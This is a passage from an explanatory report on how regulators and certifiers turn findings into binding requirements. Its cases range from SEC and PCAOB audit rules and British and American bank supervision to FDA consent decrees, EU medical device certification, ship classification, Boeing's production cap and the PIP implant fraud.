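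The SEC estimates that 80.8% of roughly 6,000 companies would be exempt from the compulsory audit, the National Law Review reports, but that figure includes companies that are already exempt. A better measure of the change is the SEC's highest category, where the audit is already compulsory. It would shrink from 35.4% of companies to about 19.2%, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Significant Amendments to Filer Status and Disclosure Requirements*. At least 16% of companies would therefore no longer need the audit, probably along with many more from the category below.

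The SEC's best argument is that the exempt companies account for only 6.5% of total public float, so the audit would still cover nearly all the money investors have at stake. It also argues that reporting costs have discouraged companies from going public. The number of domestic companies reporting to the SEC fell from 9,208 in 2009 to 5,466 in 2024. But 2009 was a peak, seven years after Sarbanes-Oxley, so the Act can't be the whole explanation.

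The share of money covered is also a poor guide to where controls fail. Small companies have fewer people to divide tasks among, and AS 2201 says that controls against senior managers overriding the rules may be particularly important at such companies. A small company's investors can lose everything they put in, even if the sum is a tiny part of the national total.

Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected on legal grounds as well. He argued in a letter to the SEC that Congress designed emerging growth status as a temporary stage with fixed exits, and that the proposal would make lighter rules the permanent default for most companies. He doubts that Congress authorized the SEC to go that far. In November, A&O Shearman wrote in *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) that it expected final rules on several SEC projects in early 2027. The old thresholds apply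 until the SEC adopts this proposal.

### Illegal acts and the one-day deadlines

For illegal acts, Congress wanted something faster than the annual report. Section 10A, which it first enacted in 1995, requires the auditor to take a series of steps when it comes across evidence that the company may have broken the law. Suppose the retailer's auditor finds payments that look like bribes to customs officials. Under the text in the U.S. Code, the sequence is:

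1. The auditor determines whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred. If so, it considers the effect on the accounts, including possible fines and damages.
2. As soon as practicable, the auditor informs management and makes sure that the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
3. The auditor then considers the company's response. It must report directly to the board if it concludes that the act has a material effect on the accounts, that senior management has not taken timely and appropriate action and the board has not made it do so, and that this failure would justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation.
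4. The company must notify the SEC within one business day of the board receiving that report, and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor must resign or send its report to the SEC within one more business day. An auditor that resigns must send the report anyway, by the same deadline.

If the board receives the report on a Monday, the company has until the end of Tuesday to tell the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor has until the end of Wednesday to do so. The auditor still has this duty after resigning. Otherwise, a quiet resignation would be the easiest way out for the company and the auditor, and would leave investors uninformed.

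The section also protects an auditor from private lawsuits over the findings and conclusions in a report it sends to the SEC under these rules. An auditor that wilfully fails to send such a report faces a civil penalty, as does anyone else who caused the failure.

The retailer can avoid the notice by dealing with the bribery in time. The auditor judges whether the response was timely and appropriate but does not prescribe it, so section 10A gives force to the finding and leaves the remedy to the company. Like the third degree of force in the first section, it works by bringing in a regulator, but here the auditor must start that process once the conditions exist.

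The deadlines apply only after the auditor has reached three separate conclusions, each unwelcome to the client. Until then, an auditor that wants to avoid a confrontation can keep investigating, or accept a weak response as appropriate. Ordinary control problems also fall outside the section. A material weakness left uncorrected for years might qualify as an illegal act, given how the SEC treated the four companies in 2019, but the auditor would still have to conclude that it had a material effect on the accounts.

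### The 12-month rule for audit firms

Because so much depends on the auditor's judgment, the PCAOB inspects a selection of each firm's audits and the firm's system of quality control, which covers matters such as training, supervision and staff assignments. It publishes serious deficiencies in particular audits at once in its inspection reports, without naming the client. Criticisms of the quality-control system start out confidential, as bank supervisors' findings do.

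The firm then has 12 months from the date of the report to address those criticisms to the PCAOB's satisfaction, and it chooses how to do so. If it fails, the PCAOB publishes them under its Rule 4009(d).

The PCAOB's rule is nearly the reverse of the DSA's, under which a platform publishes its auditor's recommendations whether or not it has acted on them. A firm that receives a criticism from the PCAOB can still prevent its publication by fixing the problem, so it has a strong reason to do so. But giving the firm this chance delays disclosure to the public. By the time a criticism is published, the work it concerns is more than a year old, and companies have kept hiring the firm in the meantime. The threat of publication is also weaker for a firm with few listed clients to lose.

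Some firms miss the deadline. On 1 September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) expanded two earlier reports to include criticisms that the firms had not fixed. It had expanded one report in March and two in January. These five failures do not show how often firms fix the problems, because the count leaves out the firms that satisfied the board.

Better figures exist on the audits themselves, but they are hard to interpret. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 18 of the 30 BDO audits they reviewed in 2024, and far fewer the following year, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The four largest firms also improved sharply. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) put the odds of their combined improvement arising from random variation at 1 in 14,000, and concluded that the audits, the inspection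 methods or the regulator's attitude must have changed.

Those odds make luck an unlikely explanation, but they can't show whether auditing improved or inspections became gentler. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* quotes the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, describing the inspected audits as a "non-statistical sample". If inspectors picked easier audits in 2025, the deficiency rate could fall steeply without any firm doing better work.

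A bill in Congress proposed to abolish the PCAOB, though the SEC approved a budget that let it continue. The PCAOB completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, down 27% and the lowest number since 2021, according to Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. CFO Brew reported salary cuts and the replacement of nearly the whole board. In August 2026 the PCAOB was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026). But in September it defeated a constitutional challenge to its disciplinary proceedings, according to Plotnick's *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win* (2026).

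Logothetis, who spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the four largest audit firms, wants inspectors to focus more on quality-control systems and less on a handful of individual audits. There is a good case for this, since a firm with poor training will keep producing poor audits however many inspectors catch. A new quality-control standard, QC 1000, was due to take effect in December 2025, but the PCAOB postponed it by a year, according to its *All Inspections Updates*, and proposed further amendments in June 2026.

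If the change leads inspectors to record more of their criticism as quality-control problems, and the confidentiality rule stays the same, the public will see less of that criticism at first. Disclosure will then depend more on the 12-month rule. The PCAOB is also reconsidering its approach to remediation. Discussion papers for a group of outside advisers it set up in May 2026 cover both remediation and inspection reporting.

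## Letting a supervisor turn a finding into an order

Under supervision, a reviewer's finding binds a firm only once the supervisor adopts it in an order. The reviewer may be an outside expert, as in Britain's skilled person reviews, or one of the supervisor's own examiners, as in American banking. Most firms act before an order arrives because they expect one, so a supervisor's reluctance to issue orders can go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

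### How Britain appoints an outside reviewer

Two authorities supervise British financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects customers and oversees markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound. Section 166 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets either demand a report on a firm from a "skilled person", an outside expert such as an accountant, lawyer or actuary.

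The regulator begins with a written notice setting the subject, scope and timetable. It then appoints the reviewer itself or tells the firm to do so. A firm may propose a candidate, but the regulator must approve the choice. According to *Reports by skilled persons* (2019), the FCA considers whether the candidate is detached enough to be objective. For example, a consultant who helped build a computer system may be the wrong person to judge it. The FCA will sometimes accept the firm's own auditor to save money, which seems risky. It may prefer to appoint the reviewer itself when the matter is urgent or sensitive, or when one report covers several firms.

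The firm pays for the review no matter who appoints the reviewer. Platforms also pay their auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act, but a British firm has less influence over its reviewer. The firm's contract with the reviewer must require the reviewer to tell the FCA about suspected serious breaches and any doubts about the firm's survival. The firm must waive confidentiality for this purpose, and the FCA can enforce these clauses in court. The firm and its past and present suppliers must give the reviewer reasonable help, and a court can order them to do so.

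When the firm appoints the reviewer, the firm normally passes the report to the FCA and can add written comments first. This gives the firm a chance to press for softer wording. The FCA has some protection, because it can ask for the drafts the firm saw and discuss the final report with the reviewer without the firm present.

### From recommendation to requirement

Suppose a payments company has been opening accounts without properly checking who its customers are. The skilled person recommends that it recheck 40,000 existing customers and open no new accounts until it has finished. The company agrees to the recheck but refuses to stop opening accounts.

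The company has broken no duty to the skilled person, whose recommendations have no legal force. But under section 55L of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the FCA can impose a requirement on the company on its own initiative if the company is failing, or likely to fail, the minimum conditions for its licence. It can also do so if a requirement would be desirable to advance one of its operational objectives, which include protecting consumers. This second ground is very broad. The FCA doesn't have to prove that the company broke a rule, whereas the European Commission had to establish an infringement before it could fine X. The PRA has a matching power under section 55M, but must consult the FCA before using it.

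The FCA might prohibit new accounts altogether, as the skilled person proposed, or allow a hundred a day. Either way, the company must obey the requirement and can be fined if it doesn't. It can challenge the decision in court, before the Upper Tribunal. The regulator, and possibly a judge, can therefore catch any mistake by the skilled person before it binds anyone.

Companies often apply to have a requirement placed on themselves, usually after the FCA has made clear that it will otherwise impose one. Linklaters, a law firm, reported that the FCA increased its use of both voluntary and imposed requirements in 2024/25. The FCA also warns that even a report it commissions purely for diagnosis may lead it to appoint an investigator or take enforcement action.

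The FCA can then use a skilled person to oversee the remedial work and report on whether the firm meets its milestones. This gives the regulator an independent check before it decides whether to close the matter, and the firm again pays for it.

### Numbers and costs

The FCA and the PRA publish how many reviews they commission and roughly what these cost. The table combines their annual figures with quarterly ones from the FCA's *Skilled person reviews* and the PRA's *Skilled Persons Reviews commissioned in Q1 2026/27*.

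| | FCA | PRA |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews commissioned in 2025/26 | 31 | 14 |
| Of these, regulator hired the reviewer | 5 | 0 |
| Cost | £47.6 million for 19 completed reviews | £7.0 million, estimated, for the 14 commissioned |
| Average cost | £2.5 million | £0.5 million |
| Reviews commissioned in the latest quarter | 8 (April–June 2026) | 4 (March–May 2026) |

The averages are not directly comparable, because the FCA's is based on the cost of completed reviews and the PRA's on the estimated cost of new ones. The costs behind the FCA's average also vary widely. Three reviews of insurers and insurance intermediaries cost about £625,000 in total, according to the FCA (2026), which leaves an average of about £2.9 million for the other sixteen. A bill of that size would be a serious penalty for a small firm, even if the reviewer found nothing.

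The PRA commissioned 14 reviews, down from 28 the year before. At the FCA, 27 of the 31 reviews concerned firms without a dedicated supervision team, and 12 concerned financial crime. The FCA seems to use outside reviewers mostly where its own staff know the firm least, which is sensible.

These figures cover what the system costs, but not how many recommendations the firms carried out or how often a review ended in a requirement, so an outsider cannot tell whether the system works.

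### Why banks obey their examiners

American bank examiners are officials, so their findings already come from the supervisor, but an examiner's criticism is still not a formal order. The three federal agencies that supervise banks are the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Federal Reserve. Their main tool for routine criticism is the "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a written finding that goes to the bank's board and that the bank is supposed to correct. OCC examiners were using the phrase by 1951. The Federal Reserve also has a more urgent version, the "matter requiring immediate attention".

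In a rule published in the Federal Register (2026), the OCC and FDIC say that a bank must take corrective action in response to an MRA, but that failing to do so is not by itself an "unsafe or unsound practice", one of the main legal grounds for a formal order. An agency that wants to punish a bank for ignoring an MRA must therefore prove something more, such as a violation of law. American Action Forum, a think tank that favours limits on examiners' discretion, describes MRAs as informal communications that "often operate as de facto mandates".

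Banks have good reasons to treat matters requiring attention (MRAs) as orders. The examiners will return, and they rate the bank on a scale from 1 to 5. A poor rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums and delay a merger. The same agency will decide the bank's next application, so few chief executives would fight it over a paperwork finding. Ratings and MRAs are also confidential, so a bank can comply without public embarrassment but can't publicly dispute them.

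If a bank does not correct the problem, the agency can escalate roughly as follows:

1. It repeats the MRA, usually with a firmer deadline, and may lower the bank's rating.
2. It asks the board to sign an informal agreement, often called a memorandum of understanding, which a court would not enforce.
3. It issues a cease-and-desist order, normally with the bank's consent. This order is public and legally binding.
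4. It fines the bank for each day of a violation or of certain reckless practices.
5. In the extreme case, the FDIC ends the bank's deposit insurance, which few banks could survive.

The agency may skip steps, and nothing in this sequence obliges it to move from one to the next.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups in California, failed on 10 March 2023 with 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks had. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published a critical review of its own work that April, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The dates below come from that review.

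| Date | What the supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on how the bank planned for a loss of cash, two of them requiring immediate attention |
| May 2022 | Issued three findings requiring immediate attention, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Lowered their ratings of the bank's management and began to prepare a memorandum of understanding |
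| November 2022 | Issued a finding on how the bank modelled the risk from rising interest rates |
| March 2023 | Had still not delivered the memorandum when the bank failed |

The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. When it announced a loss on bond sales, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. The examiners had identified the two most important weaknesses, the shortage of ready cash and the exposure to interest rates, but had underestimated both.

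Barr's review attributed the delay partly to the bank's rapid growth, which moved it to a different supervisory team in 2021 that took time to form its own view. The review also cited policy changes since 2018 that had encouraged supervisors to gather more evidence and build consensus before acting. Supervisors spent seven months on a memorandum that would not have been legally binding even if the bank had signed it. The bank responded to warnings from its interest-rate model by changing the model's assumptions, which lowered the reported risk without reducing the actual risk.

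A quicker order might not have saved the bank. By November 2022 interest rates had risen steeply and the bonds had lost much of their value, so an order to sell them would have turned a paper loss into a real one. An order in early 2022, soon after the first six findings, would have had a much better chance. A supervisor who waits for stronger evidence of harm may find that the remedy has by then become too expensive.

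### The new American standard

The OCC and FDIC proposed in October 2025 to narrow the grounds for an MRA. They issued the final rule on 27 August 2026, as Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) reported. The OCC also published its internal manual on MRAs for the first time. The rule takes effect on 2 November 2026. The Federal Reserve did not join the rulemaking but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

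The rule sorts examiners' criticisms by how probable and how serious the financial harm is.

| | Unsafe or unsound practice | MRA | Supervisory observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation | The same, or a violation of a banking law | Any weakness that falls short of an MRA |
| Harm to the bank's finances | Material, and either likely or already done | Material, and either reasonably to be expected in foreseeable conditions or already done | None needed |
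| Consequence | The agency may issue a formal order | The bank must correct the problem | The bank may ignore it |

A material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund can substitute for harm to the bank. The agencies refused to put a percentage on "likely" or a dollar figure on "material", so much still depends on the examiner, who must rely on "objective facts and sound reasoning". The threshold also varies with risk, so a fall in capital that counts as material at one of the largest banks might not count at a small one.

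Violations of law support an MRA only when they are substantive. The agencies treat a violation as substantive if it is widespread or repeated, does more than minimal harm to the bank's finances, records or customers, calls for more than minimal compensation, or involves insiders enriching themselves. The agencies can tell a bank to correct a lesser violation. If an FDIC-supervised bank hasn't done so by the next examination, the FDIC can issue an MRA.

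The observations in the last column differ most from the old approach. An examiner is not allowed to ask for a plan to fix the weakness or to track whether the bank has fixed it. The examiner also cannot turn a suggestion into an MRA just because the bank declines it year after year. The agencies can still use the weakness to support a lower rating, even though the examiner was not allowed to ask the bank to correct it.

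Suppose fourteen former employees of a large bank can still log in to one of its payment systems. The agencies acknowledge that a computer security weakness can justify an MRA, depending on the probable financial harm and any other controls that limit it. To issue one, the examiner would have to argue that misuse of the logins could reasonably be expected to materially damage the bank's finances. If the system handles only small payments, the bank will probably receive an observation instead, and may leave the accounts open.

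In an important change from the proposal, the agencies' final rule leaves individual bankers under the old standards for unsafe practices. The proposed definition would have covered them as well as banks. A loan officer at a giant bank could then have lost a great deal of money without materially harming the bank, escaped any action on this ground, and moved to a smaller bank to do it again.

### Arguments for and against the rule

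Supporters argue that examiners had come to focus too much on paperwork. A bank with dozens of open MRAs on documentation may miss the one about its bonds. They also object that MRAs moved decisions from public rulemaking to private instructions for individual banks, a fair complaint about any system of confidential findings. A written standard should also make appeals easier, because the bank can argue about whether the examiner met it.

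Another complaint, which the agencies admit is often true, is that MRAs stay open long after the bank has finished the repair, because examiners want to see whether the repair will last. A count of open findings can therefore exaggerate how much a bank has left undone. The agencies left this problem for later. Some waiting period is reasonable, though, because a control that works at first may lapse within months.

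Opponents think the new tests make supervisors intervene too late. They argue that once material harm is likely, there may be little left to prevent, and that a small chance of disaster may never count as likely. The agencies reply that an MRA requires a lower probability of harm than a formal order does. Opponents also regard weak policies and procedures as early signs of financial trouble. The agencies respond that critics have not demonstrated this link and that it does not match their own experience as supervisors, but they offer no data of their own.

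Both sides can cite Silicon Valley Bank. The agencies contend that the new standard could have caught the bank's problems, since a steep rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022. They are probably right about the interest-rate finding. The three findings of May 2022, on the board, risk management and internal audit, would have been harder to justify, because the examiner would have had to connect each one to material financial harm. In any case, the supervisors had findings but had not decided what to do about them, and the rule sets no deadline for that decision.

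The OCC expects that issuing fewer MRAs will save its 986 institutions more than $100 million a year, or about $100,000 each. The FDIC first estimated that Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost the deposit insurance fund $20 billion, or 200 years of savings at $100 million a year. This comparison counts against the rule only if the rule makes failures more likely. The OCC thinks that is unlikely but concedes that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of some risks.

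### From an FDA observation to a court order

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food, drugs and medical devices, usually needs a court's help to stop a manufacturer. Its inspectors finish a visit by listing any significant problems on Form 483. Each entry is an inspector's observation, made before the agency has decided whether the firm broke the law. Firms have no duty to reply, but nearly all do. If a reply arrives within 15 business days, the FDA generally considers it before deciding whether to send a warning letter.

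A good reply identifies the cause of each problem, gives dates for the repair, and includes evidence of what the firm has already done. If the FDA finds the reply inadequate and the violations serious, it can send the warning letter, which it publishes. In the letter, the agency explains its view of the law and asks for a reply, usually within 15 working days. The letter is still not an order, but customers and investors can read it, and the FDA may refuse to approve new products from the factory until the firm has dealt with the problems.

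To get a binding order, the FDA normally asks the Justice Department to seek an injunction. Most firms settle by agreeing to a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides have negotiated. A firm that violates the decree can be held in contempt of court.

Philips Respironics, which makes breathing machines for people with sleep apnoea, came under a consent decree in April 2024. It had recalled millions of devices in June 2021 because the foam that muffled their noise could crumble into the air the patient breathed. FDA inspectors visited its Pennsylvania factory from August to November 2021 and listed their observations on a Form 483, including that the company had known of complaints about the foam for years. In March 2022 the FDA departed from its usual process and used a special power over medical devices to order Philips to do more to notify patients about the recall. The consent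 decree, which came 29 months after the inspection ended, restricts the production and sale of new machines in the United States until the company meets the FDA's conditions. It also requires the company to hire independent experts.

Many FDA decrees give these outside experts unusual authority by requiring the firm to correct, by a fixed deadline, any problems they report, unless the FDA tells it otherwise. The expert's finding therefore binds by default, whereas a skilled person's recommendation binds only if the FCA acts. The FDA approach removes the risk that a finding goes unenforced because the supervisor hesitates, but courts have agreed to it only for firms that had already failed to correct themselves.

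### An experiment with extra inspections

Supervisors can respond to a record of missed problems by inspecting more often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018) tested whether this works at factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They worked with the state's pollution regulator, which could order a factory to close or have its water and electricity cut off, but had too few staff to visit every plant as often as its own rules required.

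The sample contained 960 plants. The researchers chose half of them at random to receive extra inspections, which roughly doubled how often inspectors came. The regulator went on inspecting the other half as it saw fit. The researchers then had pollution measured at both groups. (They ran a separate experiment on how factories pay their auditors in the same state.)

The extra inspections raised compliance only slightly and did not clearly reduce average pollution. Inspectors found more violations at the plants they visited more often, but this rarely led to heavy penalties. The regulator reserved those for extreme polluters and typically sent another letter to plants that slightly exceeded the limit. Inspections assigned at random also found fewer extreme polluters than the visits its own staff had chosen.

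The researchers used these results to model how the regulator chose which plants to inspect. They estimated that it inspected half the plants less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. In the model, inspections targeted by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. Unlike the weak effect of the extra visits, this estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

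The experiment supports giving supervisors discretion over where to look, at least when they know the industry. Gujarat's inspectors had years of experience with these plants, and a supervisor new to its industry would know much less about where to look. The experiment gives weaker support for discretion over what to do with a finding. Concentrating penalties on the worst offenders may have been the best use of a small staff, but it also taught the owners of other plants that a moderate violation carried little penalty. A legislature could let the supervisor choose its targets and still set a deadline for deciding what to do about each finding, a remedy that would also suit unanswered refusals under the Digital Services Act. Under a 90-day deadline for serious findings, the Federal Reserve would have had to decide by February 2022 what to do about the first six at Silicon Valley Bank.

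## Making a product certificate depend on fixing the finding

If the law forbids a company to sell a pump, sail a ship or deliver an aircraft without a certificate, the company has to wait until the certifier is satisfied. That wait can cost the company money, whereas a supervisor's delay usually helps it. The certifier can even be a private firm, because it can block the sale, voyage or delivery by refusing to sign.

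This advantage lasts only until the certifier issues the certificate. After that, the company can keep selling unless someone withdraws the certificate, so a certifier's hesitation helps the company, much as a supervisor's does. An expiry date restores the original pressure every few years. Between renewals, much depends on whether the certifier will act against a paying customer.

### Medical devices in Europe

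The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) sorts medical devices into four classes by risk. Manufacturers of most devices in the lowest class, such as ordinary bandages, can declare for themselves that they comply. Almost every other device needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company, before it can go on sale. (The EU AI Act gives notified bodies a similar role for some high-risk AI systems.)

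The national authority that designates a notified body can suspend or withdraw the designation if the body's work falls short. The Regulation also requires the contract between the notified body and the manufacturer to give the notified body the right to suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate. A manufacturer that wants to sell in Europe therefore has to agree in advance that its auditor can take these steps.

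Suppose a company makes insulin pumps that sound an alarm when the flow of insulin stops. Auditors from its notified body find that the factory skipped the alarm test on several batches last year and that two training records are unsigned. Certifiers commonly grade nonconformities as major or minor. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. The skipped tests would probably count as major. The missing signatures would be minor, unless enough were missing to suggest that the company wasn't training its staff.

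The grade of a finding determines how much the company must do before it gets a certificate. Under the ISO standard, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected a major nonconformity, but only needs to review and accept the company's plan for correcting a minor one.

The company writes the corrective plan itself. It might trace the skipped tests to a test bench that two production lines share, buy a second bench, and retest the pumps in its warehouse. The notified body may not advise the manufacturers it certifies as a consultant, because it would then be judging its own advice. Strictly speaking, then, the notified body's finding binds the company, and the company receives no recommendation.

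### Suspension and withdrawal

The auditors may discover the skipped tests on a later surveillance visit, when the pumps are already on sale. Article 56(4) in the European Union's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)* then requires the notified body to suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the manufacturer takes appropriate corrective action by a deadline the notified body sets. The notified body must give reasons for its decision and keep its response proportionate.

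This is stricter than the position of the British and American financial supervisors, who may escalate but don't have to. But the notified body sets the deadline and decides whether the repair is good enough, so a lenient body can delay a suspension for a long time without breaking the rule.

The IGJ, the Dutch health inspectorate, explains that a suspension is temporary and gives the manufacturer time to fix the problem. After a withdrawal, the manufacturer must repeat the whole certification process. The notified body can also limit a device to certain groups of patients or require further clinical studies. These milder measures are useful when a suspension would leave patients without a treatment they need.

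Notified bodies have differed widely in how long they take over certification. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) sets maximum times for agreements signed from 25 February 2027. A notified body will have 120 days to audit a quality system, 90 days to verify a product and 20 days to decide on the certificate. It can pause the audit period up to four times, and the product verification period up to four times, while the manufacturer deals with nonconformities or answers questions. Running out of time or interruptions is not a sufficient reason to refuse the certificate, and the notified body has to continue until it can decide on the merits.

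When a certificate comes up for renewal, the notified body must check that the manufacturer has resolved every nonconformity or has an adequate plan for doing so that the notified body has accepted. A manufacturer can therefore renew its certificate with a nonconformity still open. The rule applies equally to two missing signatures, where this is sensible, and to the alarm tests, where it would be a poor outcome.

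From 2028 notified bodies must also publish yearly figures on how long their assessments took and the median cost, which will let manufacturers compare notified bodies on speed and price. The required figures don't include how many nonconformities each body found or how many certificates it refused, so patients and doctors won't be able to compare them on rigour.

### Conditions of class for ships

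Shipping has relied on private certifiers since the eighteenth century. A classification society, such as Lloyd's Register or the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), writes technical rules for ships and sends surveyors to check that ships meet them. Societies used to give ships different grades. Today a ship is either "in class" or "out of class", according to IACS's *Classification societies* (2022). (IACS is the International Association of Classification Societies.)

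When a surveyor finds a corroded plate in a hull, the classification society can impose a "condition of class". The Turkish society Türk Loydu (2024) defines conditions of class as requirements to carry out specific measures, repairs or surveys within a time limit in order to retain class. Some societies called these requirements "recommendations", which could lead owners to think that a compulsory repair was optional. In 2018 the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) submitted a paper to a meeting of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, to clarify that the two terms meant the same thing. According to INTERTANKO's *Classification standards*, IACS settled on "condition of class" after discussions at the IMO and suggestions from flag states, the countries where ships are registered.

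A ship that loses its class usually can't trade. The main international convention on ship safety, SOLAS, generally requires ships to meet the structural, mechanical and electrical rules of a society that the flag state recognises. Flag states also require their own safety certificates, and many delegate the surveys to the same societies. IACS (2007) defines a parallel "statutory condition", a repair that must be done by a set date for the ship to keep those certificates. The corroded plate can therefore put both kinds of certificate at risk. When a ship loses class, the flag state will normally treat its safety certificates as invalid too, and inspectors in foreign ports can detain a ship without valid certificates.

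Insurers also press owners to comply. Under a standard set of London hull insurance terms from 1995, cover ends automatically if the society suspends or withdraws the ship's class, although a ship at sea stays covered until it reaches its next port. The terms also require the owner to comply with the society's recommendations on seaworthiness by the society's deadline. If the owner misses the deadline, the insurer is normally free of liability from that date. A private surveyor's recommendation therefore has a legal consequence even before the society decides whether to suspend the ship's class.

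The flag state, the insurer and the port inspector only need to check whether the ship is in class and whether any repairs are overdue. They don't need to know anything about corroded plates, which makes the arrangement easy to enforce. However, a single surveyor who makes a mistake or does someone a favour can mislead all of them.

An owner who dislikes a condition of class can move the ship to another classification society but must still make the repair. According to ABS's *Gathering Vessel Information*, a guide for owners considering a move to ABS, the owner must deal with any due or overdue surveys and recommendations at the transfer. Ships over 15 years old also need a preliminary survey of their condition. The Digital Services Act has no similar rule for platforms that change auditors, as X did.

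Shipping companies also use conditions of class to measure performance. A standard published by BIMCO, a shipowners' association, sets a target of zero conditions for each ship, and a single condition lowers the ship's rating on this measure from 100 to 0. The scoring rewards good maintenance, but it also gives a ship's manager a reason to ask the surveyor to raise a problem informally instead of issuing a written condition.

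### Boeing's production limit

Withdrawing a certificate is sometimes too drastic to be a believable threat. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, factories and individual aircraft, but it could hardly close Boeing, one of the world's two main makers of large airliners, for long. When quality failed at Boeing's factories, the FAA instead limited how fast the company could build aircraft.

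On 5 January 2024 a panel known as a door plug blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. Later that month the FAA capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. It also spent six weeks auditing Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselages. Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits and Spirit failed 7 of 13, according to press reports of an FAA presentation. At Spirit, inspectors saw mechanics checking a door seal with a hotel key card.

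The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to write a corrective plan, and Boeing delivered it at the end of May 2024. The production limit stayed at 38 aircraft a month until October 2025, when the FAA raised it to 42. In May 2026 Boeing completed the FAA's review for a rate of 47, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. Boeing had tested its system at the new rate beforehand, and FAA inspectors had examined the production lines. Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive, plans further increases of five aircraft a month, about six months apart.

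By July 2026 Boeing was studying its next production increases, according to *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026). But Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reported that output has been slow to settle at 47 because wing production has lagged.

The FAA has also used the airworthiness certificate, which every new aircraft needs before delivery. It normally lets Boeing issue these certificates on its behalf, but it took the task back for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing to issue them in alternate weeks. It restored Boeing's authority in July 2026 after an eight-month review, according to *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026).

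A production limit has two advantages over a fine. The FAA can relax it in steps as quality improves, and it puts far more money at stake. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations around the time of the accident, well under a tenth of what an airline typically pays for one 737 MAX. By comparison, the increase in the monthly limit from 38 to 47 lets Boeing build nine more aircraft each month.

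The limit was less of a burden at first than it looked, because slower work and a strike kept Boeing well below 38 aircraft a month during much of 2024. The FAA was mainly withholding future growth, which still mattered to a company with thousands of unfilled orders. A manufacturer with no plans to expand would have had much less reason to care about the limit.

Outsiders also can't easily tell what Boeing had to fix. The FAA imposed the limit before it finished the audit, and it has not published how and when Boeing corrected each of the 33 failures. The increases in the limit show that the FAA was satisfied with Boeing's production system as a whole. But anyone designing a similar scheme who wants individual findings to bind should publish which ones the company must fix before each increase.

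### The certifier's paying customer

Boeing has to get its aircraft certified by the FAA, but a medical device manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body that certifies its devices, and can look for another when the contract ends. A strict notified body therefore risks losing customers, and the patients who would benefit from its strictness have no say in which body the manufacturer chooses.

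The best-known failure of this system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved the company's quality system since 1997. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013.

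PIP deceived its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, by hiding the industrial silicone before audits. TÜV Rheinland was therefore also a victim of the fraud, but it had made the deception easy. Between November 1998 and November 2008, it visited the factory eight times, always with advance notice, and never inspected the company's business records or ordered tests on the implants.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. PIP had collapsed, so the certifier was the obvious defendant who could pay damages. Schmitt argued that if TÜV Rheinland had checked delivery notes and invoices, it would have seen that PIP was not using the approved gel.

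The case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2017 on the directive then in force. The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court accepted that certification exists to protect patients but held that national law determines when a patient could claim damages from a negligent notified body.

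The ruling favors certifiers that know little, because a certifier must look harder only when it has evidence of a problem. One that announces every visit and never examines the accounts is unlikely to find such evidence.

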